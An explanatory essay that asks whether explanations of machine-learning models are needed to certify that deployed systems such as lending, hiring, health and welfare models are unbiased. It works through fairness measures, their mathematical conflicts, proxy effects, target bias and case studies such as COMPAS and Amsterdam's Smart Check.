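# Are model explanations needed to guarantee that a deployed system is unbiased?

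## What do "explanation", "bias" and "guarantee" mean?

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a treatment or a benefit. Many are machine-learning models, which a computer fits to records of past cases without anyone writing the rules by hand. Such a model can disadvantage one group of people without anyone intending it, and the law in many countries forbids some forms of this. An organisation that deploys a model therefore needs a way to show that the model is unbiased, and a regulator needs a way to check.

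One common view is that nobody can guarantee a system is unbiased without understanding what drives the model's predictions. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) reviewed 175 articles in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* and found that some writers call such understanding a precondition of fairness, while others treat it as enough to guarantee fairness. Critics answer that bias shows up in a model's decisions, which anyone with the right data can count. The two sides often use the same words to mean different things.

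The definitions below all use the example of a lender deciding whom to approve for a loan. The lender's model takes an applicant's income, debts, years in the current job and repayment history, and produces a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the applicant will repay. The lender approves everyone whose score is above a threshold and refuses the rest. Applicants belong to group A or group B, which differ in a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. The model may or may not receive that attribute as an input.

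### Complexity and secrecy

A model is opaque if people cannot follow its workings. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term "black box" both for functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and for proprietary ones. The loan model is opaque through complexity if it combines hundreds of inputs through thousands of small decision rules, so that the lender can print out every number in it and still not understand how it works. It is opaque through secrecy if a vendor sells the scores without disclosing the formula, even if the formula is simple.

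Disclosing a model, or giving an auditor confidential access to it, solves the problem of secrecy but not of complexity. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is both secret and complex, drawing on more than 130 factors. Yet Rudin reports that three simple rules using only age and the number of past crimes predict rearrest equally well.

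### Five things that go by the name of explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a machine-learning system interpretable if it is possible to make it intelligible to people. An explanation is accordingly an account, in terms a person can understand, of what drives a model's predictions. At least five kinds are in use:

- An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can read off how each input affects the prediction. A scorecard that adds 20 points for each year in a job and takes off 50 for each missed payment is its own explanation.
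- A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in a prediction. For one refused applicant it might put down −0.20 to debts, −0.05 to income and +0.10 to years in the job.
- A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have reversed the decision. In the example of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and would have approved the same applicant at £45,000.
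- A stated reason is the text that a language model produces when someone asks why it scored an applicant as it did.
- A study of internal workings traces the computation inside the model, for instance to find which internal signals carry an applicant's sex and whether the score moves when researchers remove them.

Most of these are post-hoc explanations, computed after training for a model that is not itself readable. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what drives the model, and it can match the model's outputs without being faithful. Rudin points out that most models for predicting rearrest use age and criminal history but not race. Since both inputs correlate with race, a rule such as "this person will be arrested because they are black" could reproduce many of the predictions while misdescribing how the model made them.

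Counterfactuals differ from most explanations, which are meant to convey a model's internal logic. As Wachter and colleagues stress, a counterfactual describes how the decision depends on external facts, and a lender can supply one without looking inside the model. It can be exactly true and still reveal little, because no single counterfactual lists everything that affects the score. Paying off a car loan might have reversed the same refusal, and so might two more years in the job. Finding a counterfactual is also close to what critics of explanation call testing, which means changing an input, running the model again and checking the output.

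### Senses of bias

Disparate treatment means deciding differently because of a protected attribute. Write f(x, A) for the decision on an applicant from group A with finances x. The plainest case is then

f(x, A) ≠ f(x, B) for some x,

so that two applicants with the same finances get different answers. The formula does not catch a lender who deliberately excludes group B by means of a proxy, a permitted input (a postcode, say) that carries information about the protected attribute.

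Disparate impact is a matter of results. A rule that is neutral on its face has markedly worse results for one group, whatever anyone intended. The usual measure is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group:

impact ratio = P(approved | B) / P(approved | A).

A value below 0.8 breaches the US four-fifths rule. Whether disparate impact is unlawful depends on the field. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, removed it from its fair-lending rules effective 21 July 2026, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Lenders can still be liable for it on home loans under the Fair Housing Act and under some state laws, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026).

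Demographic parity is stricter and requires equal selection rates, or an impact ratio of 1. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) repeats two objections to it. A lender could satisfy it by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each group. And if the groups repay at different rates, even a model that predicts every repayment correctly fails it.

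They propose comparing errors instead. Let Y = 1 stand for an applicant who would repay and Y = 0 for one who would not. Their criterion of equalized odds requires

P(approved | Y = y, A) = P(approved | Y = y, B) for both y = 0 and y = 1,

so that good risks have the same chance of a loan in both groups, and so do bad risks. A looser version, equal opportunity, makes the demand only for those who would repay. Another candidate is calibration within groups: of the applicants with a score of 0.7, about 70 per cent repay, in group A and in group B alike.

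"Bias" also has an older statistical sense that involves no protected group. Predictions are biased in this sense if their average difference from the outcomes is not zero. Suppose the lender's software records a missing income as zero. Everyone who leaves the field blank then gets too low a score, so the predictions for these applicants are biased. If the two groups leave the field blank equally often, comparing them may not reveal the error.

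### Measures that conflict

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each group, and 800 in A and 600 in B would repay. In A, the lender approves 720 people who would repay and 80 who would not. In B, it approves 540 who would repay and 60 who would not.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, among all applicants | 80% | 60% |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 90% | 90% |
| Approved, among those who would not repay | 40% | 15% |
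| Repaying, among those approved | 90% | 90% |

The impact ratio is 0.75, which breaches the four-fifths rule. The lender can correctly reply that creditworthy people have the same chance of approval in both groups and that an approval carries the same risk in both.

Nor is the mismatch an accident of the figures. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, sets out an equation that ties the quantities together:

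FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here p is the base rate (the share of a group that would repay), PPV the share of approved applicants who repay, FNR the share of repayers whom the lender refuses, and FPR the share of non-repayers whom it approves. With PPV at 0.9 and FNR at 0.1 in both groups, FPR is 4 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.40 for A and 1.5 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.15 for B. If the base rates differ, at least one of the other three rates must differ too. If the lender loosens its rule for B and approves 160 non-repayers instead of 60, both error rates match across the groups and the impact ratio rises to 0.875. But then only 77 per cent of B's approved borrowers repay, against 90 per cent of A's.

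Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. Scores calibrated within each group can also have equal averages across groups, both among repayers and among non-repayers, only if the groups' base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The same limit applies to approximate versions of these conditions, whether an algorithm or a human assigns the scores. Reading every rule in the model would not remove the conflict.

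In the best-known case, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS rated black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, its developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally predictive for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both findings could hold because the groups reoffended at different rates, 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants in the data.

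*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) avoids the impossibility by requiring calibration only of the scores and equal error rates only of the yes-or-no decisions based on them. But by Chouldechova's equation, approved applicants would then have a different chance of repaying in each group. Which measure to give up depends on the use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false-negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false-positive rates for a decision to detain someone, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor compares with a single threshold. A claim that a model is unbiased is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure, the groups and the largest acceptable gap.

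### Three grades of guarantee

The strongest guarantee is a proof for all inputs. For the loan model, it could be a proof that f(x, A) = f(x, B) for every possible x, meaning that changing an applicant's group never changes the decision. Such a proof requires access to the model's exact formula, but a person may not need to understand the formula because software may be able to check it. The dispute over this grade of guarantee is whether access is enough without understanding. Equal selection rates and equal error rates are harder to prove because they also depend on who applies, so a proof has to assume something about the applicants.

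A weaker but often more practical guarantee is a statistical bound with a stated confidence. Suppose an auditor samples 1,000 applicants from each group and finds that the lender approved exactly 80 per cent of both. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference still extends about 3.5 percentage points either side of zero; with 100 applicants from each group, it would extend about 11. The auditor can certify that the gap is probably smaller than some figure, but not that it is zero, and only for applicants like those in the sample. The calculation requires decisions and group membership. If the measure is an error rate, it also requires outcomes, which are hard to obtain because a lender does not observe whether the people it refused would have repaid. It does not require an explanation of the model, so the remaining questions are whether the data are good enough and whether an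 explanation could reveal that they are not.

Often the most anyone can offer is a reasoned judgement from mixed evidence, such as test results, documents about the training data, complaints from applicants and perhaps explanations. The case for explanations is easiest to make here, because they need only add some support to the other evidence. The dispute is over how much weight to give an explanation that may be unfaithful to how the model works.

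### Finding, certifying and giving reasons

People also use explanations to find biases that nobody had thought to look for, which is one use among several. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that a lender may be unable to list every confound that could make a credit-scoring system discriminatory, and they see explanation as one way to reveal such gaps. For example, an attribution might assign surprising weight to the applicant's e-mail provider, and someone could then check whether it is a proxy for a protected trait.

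Certifying means showing that a named bias is absent, by a named measure and to one of the three grades. It tolerates far less error than searching for leads does. Rudin argues that nobody can trust an explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, because nobody knows which tenth is wrong. That seems right for certification, but such an explanation could still be quite useful as a source of leads, because investigators can test each lead and throw out the false ones.

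A lender gives reasons to an individual applicant. Wachter and colleagues list three aims for doing so: helping the person understand the decision, giving them grounds to contest it, and showing them what to change to get a better result next time. A lender could certify that creditworthy applicants in both groups have the same chance of approval, within two percentage points, without giving a refused applicant any idea why they were refused. It could also give every refused applicant a true and useful reason, such as too low an income, while its income rule excluded most of group B.

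## Why would explanations be thought necessary?

Explanations are thought necessary because a tester has to decide what to test for. A lender can compare approval rates for men and women because someone chose sex as the attribute and approval as the measure. If the model also mistreats people in a way nobody has thought of, the lender has no reason to run the test that would reveal it. Many researchers therefore conclude that someone has to examine how the model makes its predictions.

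### The incompleteness argument

Doshi-Velez and Kim trace the need for explanation to what they call incompleteness, meaning that the people who build a system cannot write down everything they want from it. They distinguish this from uncertainty. Sensors may leave a missile's position uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain it is and allow for that. They cannot do this for a requirement missing from the specification. In the lending example, the margin of 3.5 percentage points around the auditor's estimate is uncertainty, which a larger sample would reduce. If the auditor never thought to compare a certain group with the rest, the problem is incompleteness, and sampling more applicants would not fix it.

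Several of their examples concern bias. A lender may want a fair model but have a notion of fairness too abstract to turn into code. Even a lender that builds in protections for particular groups may overlook other biases. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, and computers learn them from large amounts of text. Researchers noticed only later that these embeddings contained gender bias, which nobody had put there on purpose. A system may also optimize a stand-in for the real goal. For example, one that chooses treatments to control cholesterol may not account for whether patients will follow them.

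In such cases, they write, people commonly fall back on interpretability, because if the system can explain its reasoning, someone can check whether that reasoning is sound. They suggest that detecting bias may call for a global explanation, which covers the patterns in the whole model. An explanation of a single refusal is more useful to someone who wants that decision justified.

Doshi-Velez and Kim do not think every system needs explaining. A system can do without explanation if its mistakes have no serious consequences, or if people have studied the problem well and validated the system in real use. They include aircraft collision avoidance among their examples, so high stakes alone do not make explanation necessary. Whether lending models need explaining then largely depends on how similar lending is to collision avoidance. Defenders of explanation can point out that people agree on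 what counts as a collision but not on what counts as a fair loan decision, and that a lender never learns which refused applicants would have repaid. Critics can reply that a legislature or regulator can choose a measure, as US regulators did with the four-fifths rule, and that lenders can then validate their models against it.

Doshi-Velez and Kim concede part of the critics' case. They note that after researchers on fairness and privacy formally defined their criteria, rigorous work flourished without needing interpretability. Where no formal definition exists, they claim only that explanations can assist a qualitative judgement, and they describe explanation as one of several ways to make gaps visible. Neither claim implies that explanations are necessary to establish fairness.

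### Biases that nobody was looking for

Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* that people would still need explanations even if measurements showed that a model was accurate and fair enough, because bias metrics only measure known attributes. An organisation may lack data on attributes such as race or disability, and the attribute that matters may be one that nobody has considered.

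Their first example is a CV that lists membership of a women's chess club. If an explanation shows that the word "woman" matters to a model's hiring recommendation, the employer has grounds to suspect a harmful bias, even without any record of applicants' sex. Amazon had a similar problem with a real hiring tool. According to Quartz's *Ways AI hiring tools reject candidates from jobs*, the tool learned from past applications, most of them from men, and took points off any CV that contained the word "women", as in "women's softball". Finding the offending word evidently alerted Amazon to the problem, but nobody could debug the program, and Amazon dropped it.

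However, any tester would know to check for sex bias. An employer with the data could have found the same bias by comparing recommendations for men and women, so the chess club example illustrates the problem of missing data better than the problem of unforeseen bias.

Madsen and colleagues give two examples of unforeseen bias. In one, a hospital that wanted staff to enter patient data into a computer accepted only candidates with computer programming experience. In the other, a system rejected applicants for a clerk's job if they did not mention floor-buffing, a way of cleaning floors. Neither rule involves a protected attribute, and no standard metric would cover either. They conclude that biases this specific come to light only through "qualitative explanations and investigations". They add that once people know of such a bias, metrics can measure the damage and become part of routine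 quality checks.

An investigation uncovered the problem in the hospital case. The example goes back to research for *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), which examines why employers overlook people who want to work. The researchers surveyed 2,275 executives and 8,720 current or former "hidden workers" in the United States, Britain and Germany, and interviewed 125 hidden workers in five countries. The main text of their report does not mention the hospital, but Joseph Fuller, who led the research, described such cases to journalists. Becker's Hospital Review's *How automated systems are hurting hospitals' hiring efforts* reports that he cited hospitals that scanned nurses' CVs for "computer programming" when they needed experience of data entry. Communications of the ACM's *Algorithmic Hiring Needs a Human Face* reports that some of what is known about screening software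 came from working backward from the people it excluded. None of these accounts mentions anyone computing an explanation of a model.

Nor would anyone have needed to, because the employers had set the requirements themselves. Recruiting software lets an employer specify a degree, a licence or a skill and then drops applicants who lack it. Fuller and colleagues found that 72 per cent of employers reused old postings for mid-level jobs with few or no changes, so requirements pile up over the years. Fuller blames the specification, telling Communications of the ACM that "code just does what it's asked to". A filter like the hospital's may be secret, but it is simple, and anyone with access to the settings could have read it.

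The same research does show how useful knowing a system's rules can be. About half of the employers screened out applicants for mid-level jobs who had been out of work for more than six months. Anyone who learns of that rule can quickly think of people it would exclude, such as those who have had a difficult pregnancy, been ill or cared for a relative. An employer who had never thought of an employment gap as a proxy might recognise the problem just by reading the list of filters.

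A better example for the argument comes from a law firm, Nilan Johnson Lewis. In 2018 one of its clients was vetting a machine-learning tool for screening CVs and found that the tool's ideal candidate was named Jared and played lacrosse. A tester is unlikely to have listed either factor in advance. Manish Raghavan, a researcher on hiring algorithms, told Communications of the ACM that lacrosse might predict success because players learn teamwork, but that it can also correlate with gender and race. The people vetting the tool inspected what drove its model and found a possible bias they had not been looking for. However, this is a single anecdote, and it cannot show how many other doubtful factors they missed.

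### The argument in four premises

The full argument for necessity can be put like this:

1. Nobody can list in advance every way in which a model might be biased.
2. A test can detect only the biases that someone has listed.
3. An explanation shows everything that drives the model's predictions.
4. A person who sees everything that drives the predictions will recognise any bias.
5. Therefore only an explanation can rule bias out.

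This is a reconstruction. Doshi-Velez and Kim claim less than the conclusion, and Madsen and colleagues doubt that current methods satisfy the third premise.

The first premise depends partly on the number of possible groups. Suppose a lender records ten yes-or-no attributes of each applicant. A group can be defined by requiring a "yes" on each attribute, requiring a "no" or ignoring it, which gives 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 possible groups. A computer could compare them all, but many would contain too few people for a reliable result, and the comparison would omit attributes that the lender never recorded. The premise also depends on what counts as bias, because the basic list is short and public if bias means a disadvantage to a group that the law protects, but endless if it includes any arbitrary rule, such as requiring programmers for data entry. How often serious biases fall outside the usual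 lists is an empirical question, and the cases above do not provide a rate.

The second premise is true of groups and measures but not of causes. If a rule about six-month employment gaps keeps more women than men from being interviewed, comparing interview rates will show the difference, even if nobody at the company suspects the rule. Madsen and colleagues are right that a metric needs a known attribute, so the tester has to think of women as a group that might be harmed, but the tester doesn't have to know in advance that employment gaps are the cause.

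The third premise is an empirical claim about explanation methods, and the word "everything" makes it a very strong one. No single counterfactual meets that standard, and an attribution for one applicant may not hold for the next. Madsen and colleagues describe a cycle in which researchers propose a post-hoc method as faithful and others then debunk it. They argue that without guarantees, nobody could tell whether a new method was faithful. They also criticize models designed to be readable, because often only one part of such a model is readable and the rest is still opaque. They conclude that explanations are needed but existing methods mostly fail to meet that need, so the field needs new kinds of explanation. This position is consistent, but it is awkward for anyone who has to certify a model now. Rudin, who wants high-stakes decisions left to interpretable models, avoids much of this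 difficulty because the premise is most plausible for a model that people can read in full.

The fourth premise depends on what reviewers know. Whoever vetted the CV tool had to know something about who plays lacrosse, and a reviewer from a country where hardly anyone plays it might have missed the bias. Experiments can measure how often reviewers recognise a bias when given an accurate explanation. The premise also assumes that every bias is visible in the factors that drive the predictions, which experiments on reviewers cannot establish.

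The first two premises are enough to show that a list of tests may leave something out, so some method of discovery would be useful. Explanations can help with discovery even if the third and fourth premises hold only some of the time, because an occasional good lead is enough. Certifying that a system is unbiased requires both of those premises to hold fully, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has ruled out bias only if the explanation left nothing out and the reviewer would have recognised any bias in it.

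Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a lending model contains some unlisted bias. Suppose too that a review of explanations would expose such a bias 60 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the review finds nothing, the chance that a bias is present falls to

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 0.15.

That halves the auditor's concern, which helps in reaching a reasoned judgement from mixed evidence. But it is far from a proof, and it is a statistical bound only if someone has measured the 60 per cent.

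Using the word "only" in the conclusion also requires assuming that there are no options besides testing and explanation. If software can prove that a model lacks a certain bias, such a proof is a third option.

### How strongly people make the claim

Deck and colleagues cut 1,003 search records to 122, then followed citations to reach their 175 articles. They sorted the claims in those articles into seven types. The right-hand column below relates each type to the uses of explanation distinguished earlier.

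| Claimed benefit of explanations | Use it mainly concerns |
|---|---|
| Achieving fairness, in no particular sense | Unspecified |
| Reporting whether a model meets a formal fairness criterion | Certifying |
| Tracing the sources of unfairness | Finding |
| Reducing unfairness | Repairing a model after a finding |
| Informing people's own judgement of fairness | Certifying by judgement; giving reasons |
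| Improving people's perception of fairness | Giving reasons |
| Letting people apply their own notion of fairness | Designing or adjusting a model |

Perceived fairness is a separate matter from the rest, because a bank could make its customers feel fairly treated without changing a single decision.

The boldest statements are of the first type. Some treat explanation as necessary for fairness. Deck and colleagues quote Leslie (2019), who calls an understanding of systems' logic and inner workings "a precondition for ensuring their safety and fairness". That sentence has some official standing because it comes from *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Safety*, a guide for the British public sector that The Alan Turing Institute produced with two government bodies, the Office for Artificial Intelligence and the Government Digital Service. Other statements treat explanation as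 sufficient. Arrieta and co-authors (2020) describe explainability as "the capacity to reach and guarantee fairness". Many more writers say only that explanations may help.

Baker and Xiang (2023) make one of the strongest claims that explanations are necessary. In *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, they review the literature and conclude that explainable AI is an essential foundation for every pillar of responsible AI, including fairness. Their evidence on fairness consists of studies in which explanations supported an assessment. Such studies can show that explanations are useful, but showing that they are essential would require evidence that assessments fail without them.

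*Hidden Workers* makes a similar jump in a box credited to the company SkyHive. The box warns employers against "black-box algorithms that cannot be audited", on the grounds that no human can interpret their calculations and that even the developer could not explain or correct a bias. The published box still includes a note that someone needs to fact-check it. This reasoning depends on the assumption that auditing an algorithm requires interpreting its calculations, which critics deny.

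Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a more careful case in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He writes that opacity keeps AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses, because developers cannot fully limit a model's behaviour and a few mistakes could do great harm. He argues that looking inside models could greatly improve developers' ability to bound the possible errors. His argument is about certifying models against errors in general, and he does not claim that interpretability is the only way to do so. His other example is mortgage lending, where the law requires decisions to be explainable. A lender would have to give reasons even if it had already proved its model free of bias.

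Deck and colleagues argue that explanations are not necessary, because anyone can show that a model meets a formal fairness criterion by reporting its classification rates for each group, as Chouldechova did for COMPAS. An auditor could show in the same way that the lender in the loan example approved equal shares of the two groups' good risks. Deck and colleagues also argue that explanations are not sufficient, because people can scrutinise a fully transparent model and still find it unfair. For example, a scorecard could be easy to read and openly take off 50 points for living in a neighbourhood where most of group B lives.

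The approval figures show only that the model is free of one named bias, and people who think explanations are necessary can reply that they wanted it cleared of every bias. That is impossible with or without explanations, because the common measures of bias conflict when base rates differ. If a certificate names the bias it covers, that bias can be tested for without listing all the others. But the incompleteness argument still applies to choosing which bias to name. A lender could hold a sound certificate that its model treats men and women equally while the model penalised people returning from long illness, and reading the model might be what first prompted someone to check for this.

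## If we knew exactly which inputs a model uses, would that rule out bias?

The argument for explanations assumes that a person who sees everything that drives a model's predictions will recognise any bias in the model. To test that assumption, suppose the lender has an explanation that shows correctly and completely how every input affects every score. Real explanation tools make errors, but the problems below would remain even if they made none.

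### A gap with no weight on group membership

The simplest readable model is a linear score, which multiplies each input xⱼ by a fixed weight wⱼ and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so each group's mean score is the weighted sum of its mean inputs. Subtracting B's mean score from A's gives

gap in mean scores = Σ wⱼ × (A's mean of xⱼ − B's mean of xⱼ).

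Each input contributes its weight times the difference between the group means. This holds exactly, however strongly the inputs correlate with one another.

Suppose the lender puts a weight of 0.6 on income and 0.4 on a value assigned to the applicant's postcode, with both inputs scaled from 0 to 1. Group membership gets no weight.

| Input | Weight | Mean in A | Mean in B | Contribution to the gap |
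|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Postcode value | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Group membership | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Total | | | | 0.26 |

The mean score is 0.74 for group A and 0.48 for group B. Postcode produces more than three quarters of this gap, although someone who read only the weights would conclude that income matters most.

The gap depends on the group means as well as the weights, and the group means depend on who applies. If the lender opened a branch in a town where both groups lived in the same neighbourhoods, the gap there would fall to 0.06 without any change to the model. So even a perfect explanation of the model isn't enough to work out the gap. Anyone who has the scores and knows each applicant's group can find the 0.26 gap by comparing the groups' average scores, without knowing the weights. The weights are useful for deciding how to reduce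 the gap, because they show the lender that removing postcode would shrink it much more than removing income.

The equation covers only mean scores. Approval rates also depend on how widely the scores spread around the mean. If two groups have the same mean and the threshold is above it, the group with more widely spread scores will usually get more approvals. In a model with interactions, no single weight describes what an input does. For instance, postcode might count only for people on low incomes. A perfect explanation would describe the interaction, but the gap between groups would still depend on who applies.

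We also can't tell from the weights whether a gap of 0.26 is a bias, because the same scores may violate demographic parity and still be calibrated within each group.

### Redundant encoding

Deleting postcode works for the lender only if no other input carries the same information. Often several inputs do, which computer scientists call redundant encoding.

In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) used a standard research dataset of about 48,000 records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, treating a "yes" as an approved loan. They removed gender from the data and trained a decision tree, a model that applies a series of yes-or-no tests. The first test was on relationship status, whose possible values included "husband" and "wife", so anyone who read the tree would immediately see that it could still use information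 about gender.

Information about group membership is much harder to spot when it is spread across many inputs. Suppose a model uses 25 yes-or-no inputs, that 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B answer "yes" to each, and that the answers are independent within each group. Guessing a person's group from one input is right 60 per cent of the time, but guessing from the majority of all 25 is right about 85 per cent of the time. With 101 such inputs, this rises to about 98 per cent. A perfect explanation would list all the inputs, and none would look suspicious on its own. Someone would have to compare the combined inputs with data on group membership to discover how well they reveal a person's group.

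Banning all such combinations isn't practical. As Datta and colleagues point out, one can expect to predict any protected attribute from enough inputs, so a ban would rule out most machine-learning models. It would also rule out harmless models, because a model may have inputs that reveal a person's group but combine them in a way unrelated to that group.

### When using group membership makes a model fairer

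A model can also use a protected attribute for a good reason. Suppose a college wants to admit everyone with an ability of at least 70, and its entrance test measures group A correctly but understates group B's ability by five points. If the college ignores group membership and admits everyone who scores at least 70, applicants from B need an ability of 75 to get in. If its model instead adds five points to their scores, they need an ability of 70, the same as applicants from A.

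A reviewer who checked the explanations for protected attributes would pass the first model and reject the second. The second model admits an applicant from B who scores 67 and refuses one from A with the same score, so it does treat people differently by group. But the applicant from B has an ability of 72, while the applicant from A has an ability of 67. The second model, which uses group membership, is more accurate and arguably fairer.

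In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue that the common effort to blind algorithms to race is misleading and may do harm. In their view, someone who cares about fairness should use the same prediction function as someone who cares only about accuracy. A college can then address fairness in how it uses the predictions, for example by setting different thresholds for different groups. In an empirical college admissions example, they show that including variables such as race can increase both equity and efficiency.

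The five extra points are justified only if the test understates B's ability by five points. If the test measures both groups correctly, the extra points favor B. The explanation would be the same in both cases, so the college would have to compare how students from the two groups with the same test score perform later.

One of the two objections to this use of group membership is that it may be illegal. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the California Law Review, reports that scholars have begun to question whether designers can lawfully take race into account, because steps to prevent bias against Black people might count as intentional discrimination against white people. The article also notes that discarding demographic information makes bias harder to detect and can make it worse.

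The other objection is to treating accuracy as the standard of fairness. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, argues that most definitions of algorithmic bias reflect the decision-maker's interests, because they define bias as a departure from maximum profit. If group B's schools are worse, a test that measures ability perfectly will still keep out many of the group's members. Kasy's objection seems right as a point about values. It applies equally to any outcome test that takes the decision-maker's goal as given, and we cannot settle it by explaining the model either.

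### Bias in the target

A model learns to predict a recorded outcome, called the target. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) traces the weakness of algorithms to how people choose the target, the inputs available to the algorithm and the cases used to train it. Knowing how the inputs drive the predictions does not tell us whether the target was a good choice.

The best-known example comes from American health care, where health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one and found that Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness, than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, not how ill the patient was. Because access to care is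 unequal, health systems spend less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the scores made Black patients look healthier than they were.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the proportion of patients receiving extra help who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. If the number of places was fixed, the bias would have cut the number of Black patients in the programme by more than half.

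Even a perfect explanation of a model could fail to reveal bias. Suppose a hospital spends $1,000 per unit of need on patients in group A but only $700 on patients in group B, and offers extra help to anyone whose predicted cost is at least $7,000. Patients in group A would qualify with 7 units of need, while those in group B would need 10. The model might predict every cost correctly from past diagnoses and bills, and the explanation might describe exactly how, but neither the explanation nor a test comparing predicted with actual costs would reveal this disparity.

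Anyone who knew that the model predicted cost could have suspected the problem, so a model's target is an easy and valuable thing to check. But developers can disclose what they asked a model to predict without explaining any of its predictions. Confirming the suspicion also required a separate measure of illness.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a readable model and tested it for bias at several stages. The news organisations Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw investigated the result. Their article, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), is on the Pulitzer Center's site, and the analysis behind it is in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

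When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over this first screening. It wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a score by adding up a separate contribution from each input, and sometimes from a few pairs of inputs, so people can see what raised or lowered the score.

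Smart Check used 15 inputs, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. It flagged every application that scored above 0.56. The city deliberately left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

Before using Smart Check on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the flagged ones, without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports obtained these figures for the original model:

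| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. Although the model did not use nationality or gender as inputs, on that measure it was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. It was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

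The table also implies that the people who labelled the cases judged about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applications worth investigating, against 47 per cent of the Dutch ones. The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. Perhaps non-Dutch applicants made more mistakes on a complicated form, or perhaps the labellers were harder on them. Smart Check would have learned the same formula from the same labels either way, so nobody could tell which was true by reading the formula.

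The city then reweighted the training data. Among the cases that staff had judged worth investigating, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one, and it did the reverse among the other cases. Afterwards, Western and non-Western applicants were wrongly flagged at almost the same rate. However, the groups now differed more in the share of their flags that were wrong, and full-time parents fared worse compared with everyone else. Anyone on the city's team could read the model, but the city missed the effect on parents because it had not checked whether applicants had children.

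The city was now confident enough to try Smart Check on live cases. Smart Check's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

In the 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model, and the bias reversed. Smart Check was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at identifying cases that needed investigation. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. The city stopped the project that November and went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch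 nationals.

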